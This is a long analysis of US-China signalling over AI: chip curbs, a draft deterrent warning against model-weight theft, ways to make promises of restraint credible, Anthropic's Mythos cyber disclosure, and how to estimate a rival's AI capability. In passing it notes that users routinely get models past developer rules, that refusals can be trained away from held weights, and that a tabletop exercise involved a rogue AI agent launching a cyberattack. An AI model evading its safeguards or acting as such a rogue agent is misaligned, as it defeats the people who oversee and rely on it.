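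Xi was one possible audience. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that Trump often threatens or takes action over technology before such meetings. Congress was another possible audience, since press reports had accused the Commerce Department of ignoring chip smuggling, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. The timing may not have been a message, since The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had revealed well before the summit that officials were drafting the rule.

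It was unclear which part of the US government had sent the signal. The Commerce Department issued the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. At the summit, Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing recognised that different US agencies have "different practices" (*China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, The Straits Times, 2026). On that reading, the rule was better evidence about one part of the government than about the president.

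Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* notes that sanctions can be costly signals because they are wasteful. The chip rule will cost American firms some sales. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. But the rule exempts the systems that recommend products and posts to users, and officials will consider licences case by case. Chinese firms can also still rent computing inside the United States, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). An administration that only wanted to quiet its critics in Congress could have accepted the lost sales too, so the announcement did not show that this one was determined to hold China back.

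Strict enforcement of the rule would be better evidence, because it would bring lost sales and quarrels with five other governments month after month, much like an installment cost. It was therefore reasonable for Beijing to wait and see how Washington applied the rule.

China's reply also combined several messages. Its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, and in the same statement asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China could also retaliate simply by letting the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire after 27 November. On 24 November it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. The previous suspension had lasted a year, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension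 of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The short extension works well as a conditional threat. Beijing gives up little and will have another chance to retaliate when it ends, without announcing anything new. The extension ends about three weeks before data centres that already serve Chinese companies must have their licences, so Beijing will have to decide whether to retaliate before it has seen much enforcement. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips goes further. But nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether officials chose two months to preserve this threat or to match other deadlines in the trade truce.

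### Drafting a public warning

The United States has no declared policy on how it would respond if a foreign government stole an American company's model weights or attacked its data centres. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) called in July for a national strategy to deter such acts. They want a detailed, largely classified framework to guide officials and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. They point out that no office is responsible for producing either.

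A first attempt at the public statement might read:

> Any theft from an American AI company, or any attack on its data centres, will have the gravest consequences.

A US warning that China would face the "gravest consequences" for stealing an AI model would not be credible. Washington already calls distillation theft, so by its own account China would already have crossed the line without facing grave consequences. "Gravest" also suggests war, and China would not believe that the United States would go to war over a copied model.

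#### Precise or vague

A precise line makes violations easier to notice and the line easier to enforce, but it can also look like permission for everything it doesn't cover. If a warning covered only the theft of "complete copies of model weights", a thief could take nine-tenths of a model, or the training code, without crossing the line. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded that June. Historians disagree about whether the speech contributed to the invasion, but critics have cited it ever since.

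A vague red line discourages more kinds of behaviour than a precise one, but it invites other states to test it. In August 2012 President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving or in use in Syria would cross a red line and change his thinking. The following spring American intelligence agencies concluded that Syria had used small amounts, and it was unclear whether this crossed the line. After a much larger attack in August 2013, Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes, found little support, and accepted a deal for Syria to give up its declared stockpile. The deal removed far more chemical weapons than air strikes probably would have, but many people remember the episode as an empty threat.

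In threats over AI, it makes sense for a state to be precise about the act it wants to deter and vaguer about how it would respond. The rival then knows what to avoid, and the president can choose a response that suits the case. Gekker and colleagues similarly reject a fixed public list matching each hostile act to a punishment. They propose that researchers work out principles for a graduated response to theft, sabotage, attacks on supply chains and coercion of staff.

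#### The threat needs an assurance

A threat works only if the rival expects to be better off by complying. Thomas Schelling made this point in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a gunman who threatens to shoot if someone takes another step. The gunman must also convey that he will not shoot if the person stops.

Suppose stolen model weights would be worth 40 to China and American sanctions would do it 100 in harm, measured on the same scale. Chinese leaders will hold back if they think theft would raise the chance of sanctions by more than 40 percentage points. If they expect sanctions 60 per cent of the time after a theft and 10 per cent of the time without one, the difference is 50 points and they hold back. If they instead think the chance without a theft is 30 per cent, the difference is 30 points and they steal the weights, even though the threat is as believable as before.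 Washington could restore deterrence by making sanctions after a theft more than 70 per cent likely, or by persuading Beijing that the chance without a theft is below 20 per cent.

The second course may be easier, but the chip rule has probably made it harder. Chinese officials say the rule broke an understanding between the two presidents. If they expect new restrictions whatever they do, they have less reason to forgo a valuable theft.

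#### A better draft

> The United States will respond if a foreign government steals the weights of an advanced American AI model, or damages a data centre in the United States that trains or runs one. It will judge for itself who was responsible and raise its concerns with that government before acting. The response will be proportionate and may include sanctions. The United States will not impose these measures on a government that refrains from such acts. This warning does not apply to published research or to customers' use of American models.

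The last sentence keeps the argument over distillation out of the warning, so that the United States has some prospect of enforcing the line it draws. The second sentence deals with attribution. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government usually succeeds in identifying who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove its findings in public. A threat that depended on public proof would therefore encourage a careful thief. Speaking to the accused government first gives officials a chance to catch a mistake, though it also gives that government time to prepare.

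The president would have to decide whether to limit the threat to attacks "in the United States". That wording leaves out American-owned data centres in the Gulf, which Iran has shown it is willing to bomb. Including them would commit Washington to respond to attacks in other countries, perhaps without those countries' agreement.

The fourth sentence gives the assurance, which the United States could easily break by accident. If another department imposed similar sanctions a week later for an unrelated reason, Beijing would conclude that the promise meant nothing. Officials would have to check planned measures across the government before publishing the draft. They should also consider what American agencies are doing to Chinese laboratories. The draft does not promise that the United States will refrain from the acts it condemns, and Chinese diplomats would certainly ask about this.

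Words alone do little to make a threat credible, because a state that is bluffing can say the same thing. Officials could add a legal duty to report any confirmed theft to Congress within 30 days, which would tie the president's hands. They could also pay for backup data centres, a reducible cost. Demonstrating a cyber weapon would make the threat more vivid but help the rival defend against it. Automating the response would remove the chance to correct an error.

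A state could also send the warning privately. Shuhei Kurizaki argued in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that a private threat can work because the target can give way without public humiliation. A private warning would suit a case where intelligence agencies had found one particular intruder. A public statement is better for reaching governments that have not yet thought about stealing anything.

#### How it could misfire

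Gekker and colleagues warn that declaring AI systems off limits may draw attention to their value and vulnerability, especially if the timing is suspicious. A warning issued a week after a company announced a breakthrough could persuade Chinese leaders that the breakthrough was real and that Americans were worried about protecting it. The same warning would attract less attention in a routine update of cyber policy.

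A declared red line can also push officials into acting on poor evidence. Suppose that hackers damage a data centre in Virginia and the evidence against China is suggestive but not conclusive. The president could ordinarily wait for investigators, but after a warning, every week of waiting looks like backing down, and commentators will say so. The classified framework should therefore set out in advance, when nobody is under pressure to lower the standard, how confident officials must be before they recommend each kind of response.

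CSET recommends testing costly signals in tabletop exercises, including some with competitors. Officials could also give a draft threat or warning to people who know Chinese politics well and ask them to report on it as if to superiors in Beijing. If they read it as a sign that an American laboratory is about to succeed, the draft needs more work.

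## Assuring a rival that an AI lead will not be used against it

The draft warning assured governments only that they would escape sanctions if they left American AI alone. A rival that fears the AI itself needs a larger assurance, that the United States would not use a decisive strategic advantage, if it ever gained one, to overthrow the rival's government or end its independence. Patell and Guest call this restraint. They think it would be very hard to prove to a rival that was sure the United States would gain such an advantage and wanted to use it, and easier to prove to one that had doubts.

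### Why restraint is harder to prove than resolve

A state's strength makes its threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a study in which 1,028 Americans read a story about China demanding that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Respondents who read that China was the stronger power in the region found its threat more believable, and also thought it more likely to keep pressing US forces after getting the islands. The effect on the threat's credibility was about twice as large, so strength still helped China overall. But a state with a decisive advantage would already have all the credible threats it needed, so more strength would only make its promises harder to believe.

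American officials have had little practice at assuring rivals. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), finds that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

To prove its resolve, a state can make a sacrifice that a bluffer would not match, because a resolute state gains more from being believed. When a state tries to prove its restraint, however, a dishonest state gains more from being believed than an honest one. Suppose a war over AI would leave the leading state 40 units worse off, whatever its intentions. Being trusted is worth 40 to a restrained state, which wants only to avoid the war. It is worth 100 to an aggressive state, which would avoid the war and then gain another 60 by dominating its rival.

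| Up-front cost of the signal | Net gain to the restrained state | Net gain to the aggressive state | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 70 | Both |
| 60 | −20 | 40 | Only the aggressive state |
| 120 | −80 | −20 | Neither |

The restrained state would not accept any cost in the first column that the aggressive state would refuse. In the middle row, a very costly gesture of goodwill should alarm the rival. Patell and Guest prove the general result in an appendix. It also holds for installment costs, because the state incurs those however it later behaves.

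A penalty that falls only on a state that exploits its lead is more promising. If the penalty is at least 60, even the aggressive state gains nothing by dominating its rival, so both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. The rival still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to. Patell and Guest found a special case in which the promise would reveal intentions, where the aggressive state is so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight at once than leave its lead unused. This helps little, because the aggressive state would reveal itself by refusing to promise, and the rival would then attack.

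A state that wants its promise to be trusted has to arrange a large enough penalty for itself if it breaks that promise. Two problems make this difficult, one of which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times larger through AI, and a country that dominated the others would have little to fear from their sanctions.

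The other problem, known as type shift, is that governments and their aims change. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme after the United States and Britain had worked hard to persuade him that they would not attack him if he did. Eight years later, both countries had new leaders, and American and British air power helped to topple him. A Chinese official who believed an American president's promise not to use an AI lead against China could still worry that the next president would break it.

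In the appendix on this problem, the rival attacks if the chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive is greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 40 from war and 200 from domination, the threshold is 20 per cent. Beijing could easily put the chance that high for the United States, whose government, as Rendall and colleagues note, has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance". The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that any leader who turns aggressive will exploit the lead. A penalty of 60 for exploiting it would also restrain a later president who valued dominance at 50, though not one who valued it at 90.

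### What a leading state could offer

Public commitments are the easiest way to try to reassure a rival. A US president could vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. This would show that the president was willing to risk some embarrassment if the vow were broken, but probably not much. American voters might well forgive a broken promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish one.

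A record of keeping promises helps a state reassure a rival. In an experiment by Cebul and colleagues, some respondents read that China had kept to a deal with Vietnam over another group of islands for five years. They were about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand than those who read that it had pressed Vietnam for more, and they found its threat no weaker. A state therefore has good reason to start keeping smaller promises about AI now. Still, the experiment concerned an ordinary territorial dispute, and keeping a bargain with Vietnam is weak evidence of what a country would do once nobody could stop it. Regular talks at least let a rival notice when the leading state's aims are changing.

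Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on AI safety, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing is worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of restraint. No state wants a rival to lose control of its AI, so an aggressive government would also have good reason to share it.

**Assets in escrow** would create a more tangible penalty. The United States would hand something valuable to a third party and forfeit it by breaking its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore like the idea of keeping a large number of AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the promise held, and the host could seize or destroy them if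 Washington broke it.

The deposit would have to be worth more to the country than dominating its rival, and a deposit that large may be politically impossible. Its value would shrink as AI made the country richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or using things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as historical treasures. An aggressive state might take the deposit back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment. The host would have to be independent enough to defy Washington, but Washington does not like to send advanced chips to such countries. The chips would also be exposed to attack, as Amazon's were in the Gulf.

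**Rules for the AI's behaviour** could require it to respect other states' sovereignty. Developers publish documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that set out how a model should act, and they train the model to follow them. The United States already pledged to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter, but writing the principle into these documents would show that the government was willing to make its own AI harder to use against other states. However, users regularly get models to do things their developers forbid, and anyone who holds the model weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival could not tell from the published document whether the Pentagon was running a version that followed it.

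**Hardware limits** are restrictions built into chips that would stop an otherwise capable AI from doing certain dangerous things. Proponents of one such design said in 2025 that it might need several more years of development. Even if it worked, an AI barred from designing weapons could still do general research that its owner could use to make them.

Institutional checks would make it harder for a president to exploit a lead alone. Congress could demand to be consulted before any first strike, and the Pentagon could stop placing AI-derived weapons in its most secretive category of programme, which only a handful of legislators know about. These changes would prove that more people had to agree, and they would raise the political cost of breaking a promise. Their effect would depend heavily on the details. One 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces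 and lasted more than a week, so it would not have applied to a two-hour attack by machines. The president can also keep covert action from all but eight members of Congress, in some circumstances indefinitely. A rival might also reasonably ask what would happen if Congress wanted to exploit the lead too.

The most convincing remedy would be for the leading state to give up the ability to dominate its rival. Patell and Guest call this kind of step a foreclosure guarantee. One version is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its software would have to judge who had started a war, and both sides would have an incentive to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to determine its own location, which is much easier.

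Either version would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up most of the arsenal and the rival could confirm that no unrestricted ones existed. Today's AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee about one model offers little assurance unless it also prevents that model from helping to build a successor without the guarantee. Nobody knows how to ensure this, and a technique that did could also make bad principles permanent and mistakes in the AI's goals harder to correct.

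### The 1972 ABM Treaty

The superpowers once gave up a military option to reassure each other. By the late 1960s both were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. When American officials first proposed limiting ABMs, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said that defensive weapons were harmless. But a country with good enough defences could strike first and then block whatever the other side had left to fire back.

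The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. Each could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of completing it. Because both populations remained exposed to retaliation, each government had some assurance that the other would not attack.

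The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Missile defences of the time were expensive and worked badly, so neither side gave up much. The defences also depended on huge radars that took years to build and that satellites could see. When the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it, American intelligence found it in 1983, long before it could have made any difference. A secret AI project might be harder to find and might make a difference sooner.

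The type shift problem eventually affected the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as well. The treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. Still, it lasted about thirty years and outlasted the Soviet Union. A promise about AI might not need to last that long if the rival expected to catch up.

### How much assurance is enough

A rival may decide not to attack without being certain that it is safe. *When Do Threats Work?* describes every concession to a threat as a bet that the punishment will not come anyway, and a rival that decides not to attack makes a similar bet that the AI lead will not be used against it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states. Each of these doubts reduces the danger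 the rival perceives, so an assurance has less fear to overcome.

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get there first, and an 80 per cent chance that it would exploit its lead. They would put the overall danger at 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, which is above the 20 per cent limit in the earlier example. If American measures cut their estimate of the chance of exploitation to 60 per cent, the danger falls to 18 per cent and they hold back, even though they still think the United States would more likely than not exploit its lead. If they were certain that AI could bring dominance and that the United States would get there first, the measures would have to cut that estimate to below 20 per cent.

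The same calculation shows how an assurance could backfire. A solemn promise about weapons derived from AI might suggest that such weapons were nearly ready. If it persuaded Chinese leaders that America had a 90 per cent chance of getting them first, the danger would rise to 27 per cent despite the promise. Patell and Guest accept that several of their measures carry this risk but expect the benefits to outweigh it. The benefits seem more likely to do so if the promise comes early, as part of routine policy, than if it follows a breakthrough.

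Leaders who feared domination more would be harder to reassure. If they put the loss at 400, their limit would be 10 per cent, and the chance of exploitation would have to fall to about a third. Partial assurance is therefore most useful, and best offered, when fear is moderate.

### Making the promise matter less

Mazarr doubts that Washington and Beijing trust each other enough for promises alone to work. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the two governments formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes and show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, invest enough not to fall decisively behind, and make its society harder to damage by improving cybersecurity, dispersing data centres and planning how to operate through disruption.

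This approach has an advantage over a promise alone, because a country that can withstand an attack has less reason to care whether its rival is sincere. It suits the gradual change that Mazarr expects, but would help less if one side suddenly gained a large lead. Its parts may also conflict. Beijing could see American investment meant to avoid falling behind as an effort to increase the American lead.

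In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" more broadly, to mean that Washington should take on fewer military commitments abroad, invest in chips, data and energy at home, and rely less on punitive trade measures. They argue that nuclear weapons keep the United States secure, and that it should worry about a Chinese lead in AI only if that lead grew large enough to threaten the American homeland.

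A government that followed this advice for years would build a record that makes its assurances believable. But Lonergan and Jensen want to strengthen the United States, and they favour lighter regulation so that its technology companies can grow. A rival worried about American AI might be more frightened of a United States with fewer bases and a bigger lead. Lonergan and Jensen also observed that American military operations seemed to be increasing, so the government was not yet building that record.

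Another option is to prevent a decisive lead. IAPS notes that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's, because the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. Such a balance would remove the need for trust. Hendrycks and Khoja would maintain it with threats of sabotage, since they think American assurances would not comfort a country like Russia. More gently, the leader could share some capabilities or slow down. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, but it has also restricted the computing that Chinese firms can rent abroad. It has not said that it wants China to stay close behind, and few American politicians would want to defend that policy.

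### Does assurance concede too much?

Many of those politicians would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would do it for its own benefit. A preventive war with a near-equal would do terrible damage even to the winner, and Washington would give up only the ability to destroy other states, which it says it does not want to do.

That is a good defence of the promise, but not of every way of enforcing it. A missile that cannot enter Chinese airspace cannot be used to conquer China, but it also cannot be used to retaliate there if China attacks Japan. American allies would have reason to complain, and China might become bolder in a dispute over Taiwan. Measures such as closer congressional oversight of covert action carry much less of this risk, so a cautious government would try them first.

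A rival might also exploit the process. If hinting at preventive war brought one concession, Beijing could hint again and ask for an end to arms sales to Taiwan. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and leave it for further research. The United States could partly address it by limiting the promise to the rival's survival and refusing to attach other disputes to it. It could also ask for the same commitment in return, as it did in 1972, because China might one day hold the lead and American officials would then want to know whether they could trust its promises.

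## Showing AI capability and reading a rival's

A rival judges threats and assurances partly by what it thinks the sender's AI can do. Chinese leaders may ignore a warning if they underestimate American hacking ability, or distrust any promise of restraint if they overestimate it. Each government therefore has to decide how much of its own capability to show, and has to estimate the other's from incomplete evidence.

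### The choice to conceal or reveal

A state can't deter a rival with a weapon it keeps secret, but a rival that learns about the weapon can look for a defence or build its own. Earlier scholars had mostly studied this trade-off in crises and wars, when secrecy matters most. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long looked at long peacetime competitions, in which the political gain from showing a secret capability may outweigh the military loss. They concluded that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, since they then lose less by giving it away, or if the rival may be unable to counter it. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), Allison, Herzog and colleagues debated the further risk that the technology will spread.

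Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet missile submarines. Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that Soviet captains first had to sail close to the US coast because their missiles had a short range. Longer-range missiles later let them fire from almost anywhere, but they stayed in protected waters near home, partly because Western methods of finding them had improved. A rival that knows it is vulnerable changes its behaviour, which may or may not suit the state that revealed the vulnerability.

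Holmes adds that a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. This distinction is very important in hacking, because if American officials reveal a particular way into a Chinese network, the defenders can close it the same day. The defenders learn much less about what to fix if the officials reveal only that an American model is very good at finding ways in.

Suppose a state has a secret way to disable a rival's data centres. A war would do the state 500 units of damage. The weapon would reduce that by 50 if the rival knew nothing about it, but only by 10 if the rival had found out and fixed most of the weaknesses it exploits. The chance of war this year is 10 per cent. If the state hides the weapon, its expected loss is 0.10 × (500 − 50) = 45. If showing the weapon cuts the chance of war to 6 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.06 × (500 − 10), or about 29. Showing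 it is worthwhile if the chance of war falls below about 9.2 per cent, so even a small deterrent effect can justify giving up most of a weapon's value. But if the display frightens the rival into considering a first strike, and the chance of war rises to 12 per cent, the expected loss rises to about 59.

American officials revealed the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft before the Cold War ended, and an essay in War on the Rocks counts both as successes in a strategy to make rivals doubt their own forces and waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies these cases along with the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile interceptor tests. Congress's auditors later confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to fake a hit in the early tests to mislead Soviet observers, but they found no sign that it had faked the successful 1984 test. A government that watches a rival demonstrate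 an AI system should likewise allow that the demonstration may be faked.

A demonstration can also be a sign of weakness. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen finds that states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis to substitute for military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

### Mythos Preview as a disclosure

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a differential access programme. In Holmes's terms, Anthropic revealed the capability while withholding the means.

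A company has commercial reasons to make its product sound formidable. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos for themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. The task had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, and no earlier model had finished it. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

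Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending much more on the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

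As a signal to China, the announcement weakened the threat it revealed, at least for software that both countries use. A state that shows off a weapon hopes its rival cannot find a countermeasure, but Anthropic wanted defenders to find one. Each repair to a common browser or operating system also protects Chinese users, and may close a gap that American spies were using.

Secrecy would have protected only a short lead. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was as good at hacking as Mythos. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons of the two models used an early version of Mythos, and that the version Anthropic's partners received was clearly better. Even that version was only months ahead of GPT-5.5, and in June Anthropic released a slightly stronger successor to Mythos.

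Other governments reacted according to whether they had access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) describes middle powers as "locked out", with a choice between aligning with Washington or Beijing and coordinating among themselves. Beijing had to rely on Anthropic's account, the British tests and whatever its spies could learn. The warning from China's state security minister in September suggests that Chinese leaders had noticed the danger, but there is little sign that this made them more cautious. In the same month, American agencies accused Chinese firms of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Restricting access makes this kind of copying harder.

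The US government did not choose the timing or wording of the announcement. If the United States and China had been in a confrontation over Taiwan that week, Chinese leaders might have read the product launch as a threat.

### When the rival is ahead

Cyber Surprise, an exercise that Girven lists in the same RAND series as Two Moonshots, reversed the positions by giving China the lead in AI hacking. Officials disagreed about how much to disclose. If Washington told companies which flaws China could exploit, they could repair their systems. But Beijing would learn how much American intelligence knew, and Chinese hackers might use their access before they lost it. Keeping quiet would leave companies running software that Washington knew was unsafe.

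Announcing early can also mean blaming the wrong culprit. Predd and colleagues found that participants in Robot Insurgency, another exercise in the series, wanted incompatible responses to a global cyberattack depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France act as a cabinet facing an AI-enabled crisis. One question they faced was whether to share information about the threat with adversaries. They also depended on what the AI's developer had chosen to disclose, which is uncomfortable for a government that may have to accuse another state.

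A government in this position could quietly give the affected companies the technical details they need for repairs and delay any public statement about China until its evidence is stronger. Chinese hackers would notice the repairs, so the secret would not last long, but the government would avoid publicly committing itself to respond.

### What outsiders can measure

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
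|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Roughly how much computing a country could use | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and how well engineers use them |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are and how fast they are growing | What the computers inside are doing |
| Power use | Whether a site is running, and how hard | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Published models | The least that a developer can do | Better models that it has not released, and how much it copied |
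| Benchmark scores | How models compare on the same task | How they would do against real opponents |
| Spies and intercepts | Plans, unreleased results and leaders' beliefs | Whether the source is mistaken or lying |

Physical evidence puts an upper limit on the size of a rival's AI programme, but the actual programme may be much smaller. Suppose satellite images show a data centre with power and cooling for 300 megawatts. If each chip needs between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site holds between 150,000 and 250,000 chips. If between 20 and 80 per cent of them are training a new model while the rest serve customers, the number in training is between 30,000 and 200,000. An analyst who reports only the top figure could overstate the number by a factor of nearly seven, even before considering whether the rival has better algorithms.

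A data centre's pattern of power use gives a slight clue to whether it is training a model or serving customers, because customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day while a long training run draws power more steadily. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work, and a government that knows its data centres are being watched by satellite has a reason to arrange this.

Published models and scores give only a minimum estimate of a rival's AI capability. Scores can understate what a published model can do, because they depend on how much computing the tester allows. The AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving when the budget ran out. A state that used more computing would get more from the same model. Benchmarks also stop separating the best models once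 those models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI suggests that this helped to hide the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos until harder tests appeared.

Test results also depend on the version of the model. In the institute's first tests, Mythos could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system. According to Epoch AI, the version that partners received later finished it in three of ten attempts. The institute's result was soon out of date even though the institute was friendly and had direct access, so a foreign intelligence service should be slow to rule out a capability.

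Spies can in principle detect what satellites and tests cannot, but only if they look in the right place. Graylin writes that DeepSeek's advances surprised Beijing as well as Washington. If Beijing missed advances by a firm in its own country, Washington is unlikely to detect every such advance from abroad.

### How far behind is China?

In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney thought China was about six months behind the United States. A year later Graylin estimated two to three months, but he gives no source. In July 2026 Defense One quoted a remark that China was "three to five months behind us" in the kind of hacking that Mythos can do. These figures suggest a gap of roughly three to six months between the best released models in late 2026, but a gap of two or eight months would not be surprising. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos shows how uncertain such measurements are even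 when the model and its scores are known.

Release dates can also mislead. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches one an American company released four months earlier. If the American company held its model back for three months before release and the Chinese company held its model back for one, the true gap is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. If the American company waited one month and the Chinese company waited five, there is no gap.

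The answer also depends on the task. Graylin argues that Chinese video generators are better than American ones. For a military planner, the most relevant gap is between the systems each side has in service. Graylin notes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work, which is longer than most estimates of the whole American lead. Chinese forces could therefore be using better models than American forces even while American laboratories are four months ahead, if the Chinese adopt new models faster. Outsiders know little about how quickly they do.

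### Two Cold War mistakes

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had little direct evidence, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build and mostly assumed it was building that many. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap". In June 1961 the main American intelligence estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 50 to 100. In September, analysts used better satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the real number was even lower.

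The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet missile force, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few missiles. In the AI race, companies that want subsidies and officials who want larger budgets have similar reasons to believe that China is strong. An analyst who counts Chinese chips and assumes that they are all training one giant model would also repeat the error of 1961.

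Khrushchev's bluff eventually harmed him. It helped justify a large American missile programme, and in October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. His speech was a good example of partial disclosure because it gave the conclusion without revealing the satellite evidence behind it. But it humiliated Khrushchev, and some historians think the humiliation contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

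Soviet leaders made the opposite mistake about intentions. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to look for signs that the West was preparing one, such as lights burning late in defence ministries. Another sign was a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

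Moscow also fed thousands of pieces of data into a computer model that expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, Soviet analysts felt safe at 60 per cent and thought anything below 40 would be dangerous. By 1984 the figure was about 45. The model made a vague fear look measured, even though its figures depended on guesses about how to compare two whole societies.

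This was the background to the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. The exercise used changed message formats and periods of radio silence, which looked like items on Moscow's list. Soviet commanders readied some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, learned of this and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. The 1990 review described his decision as fortunate but based on incomplete information.

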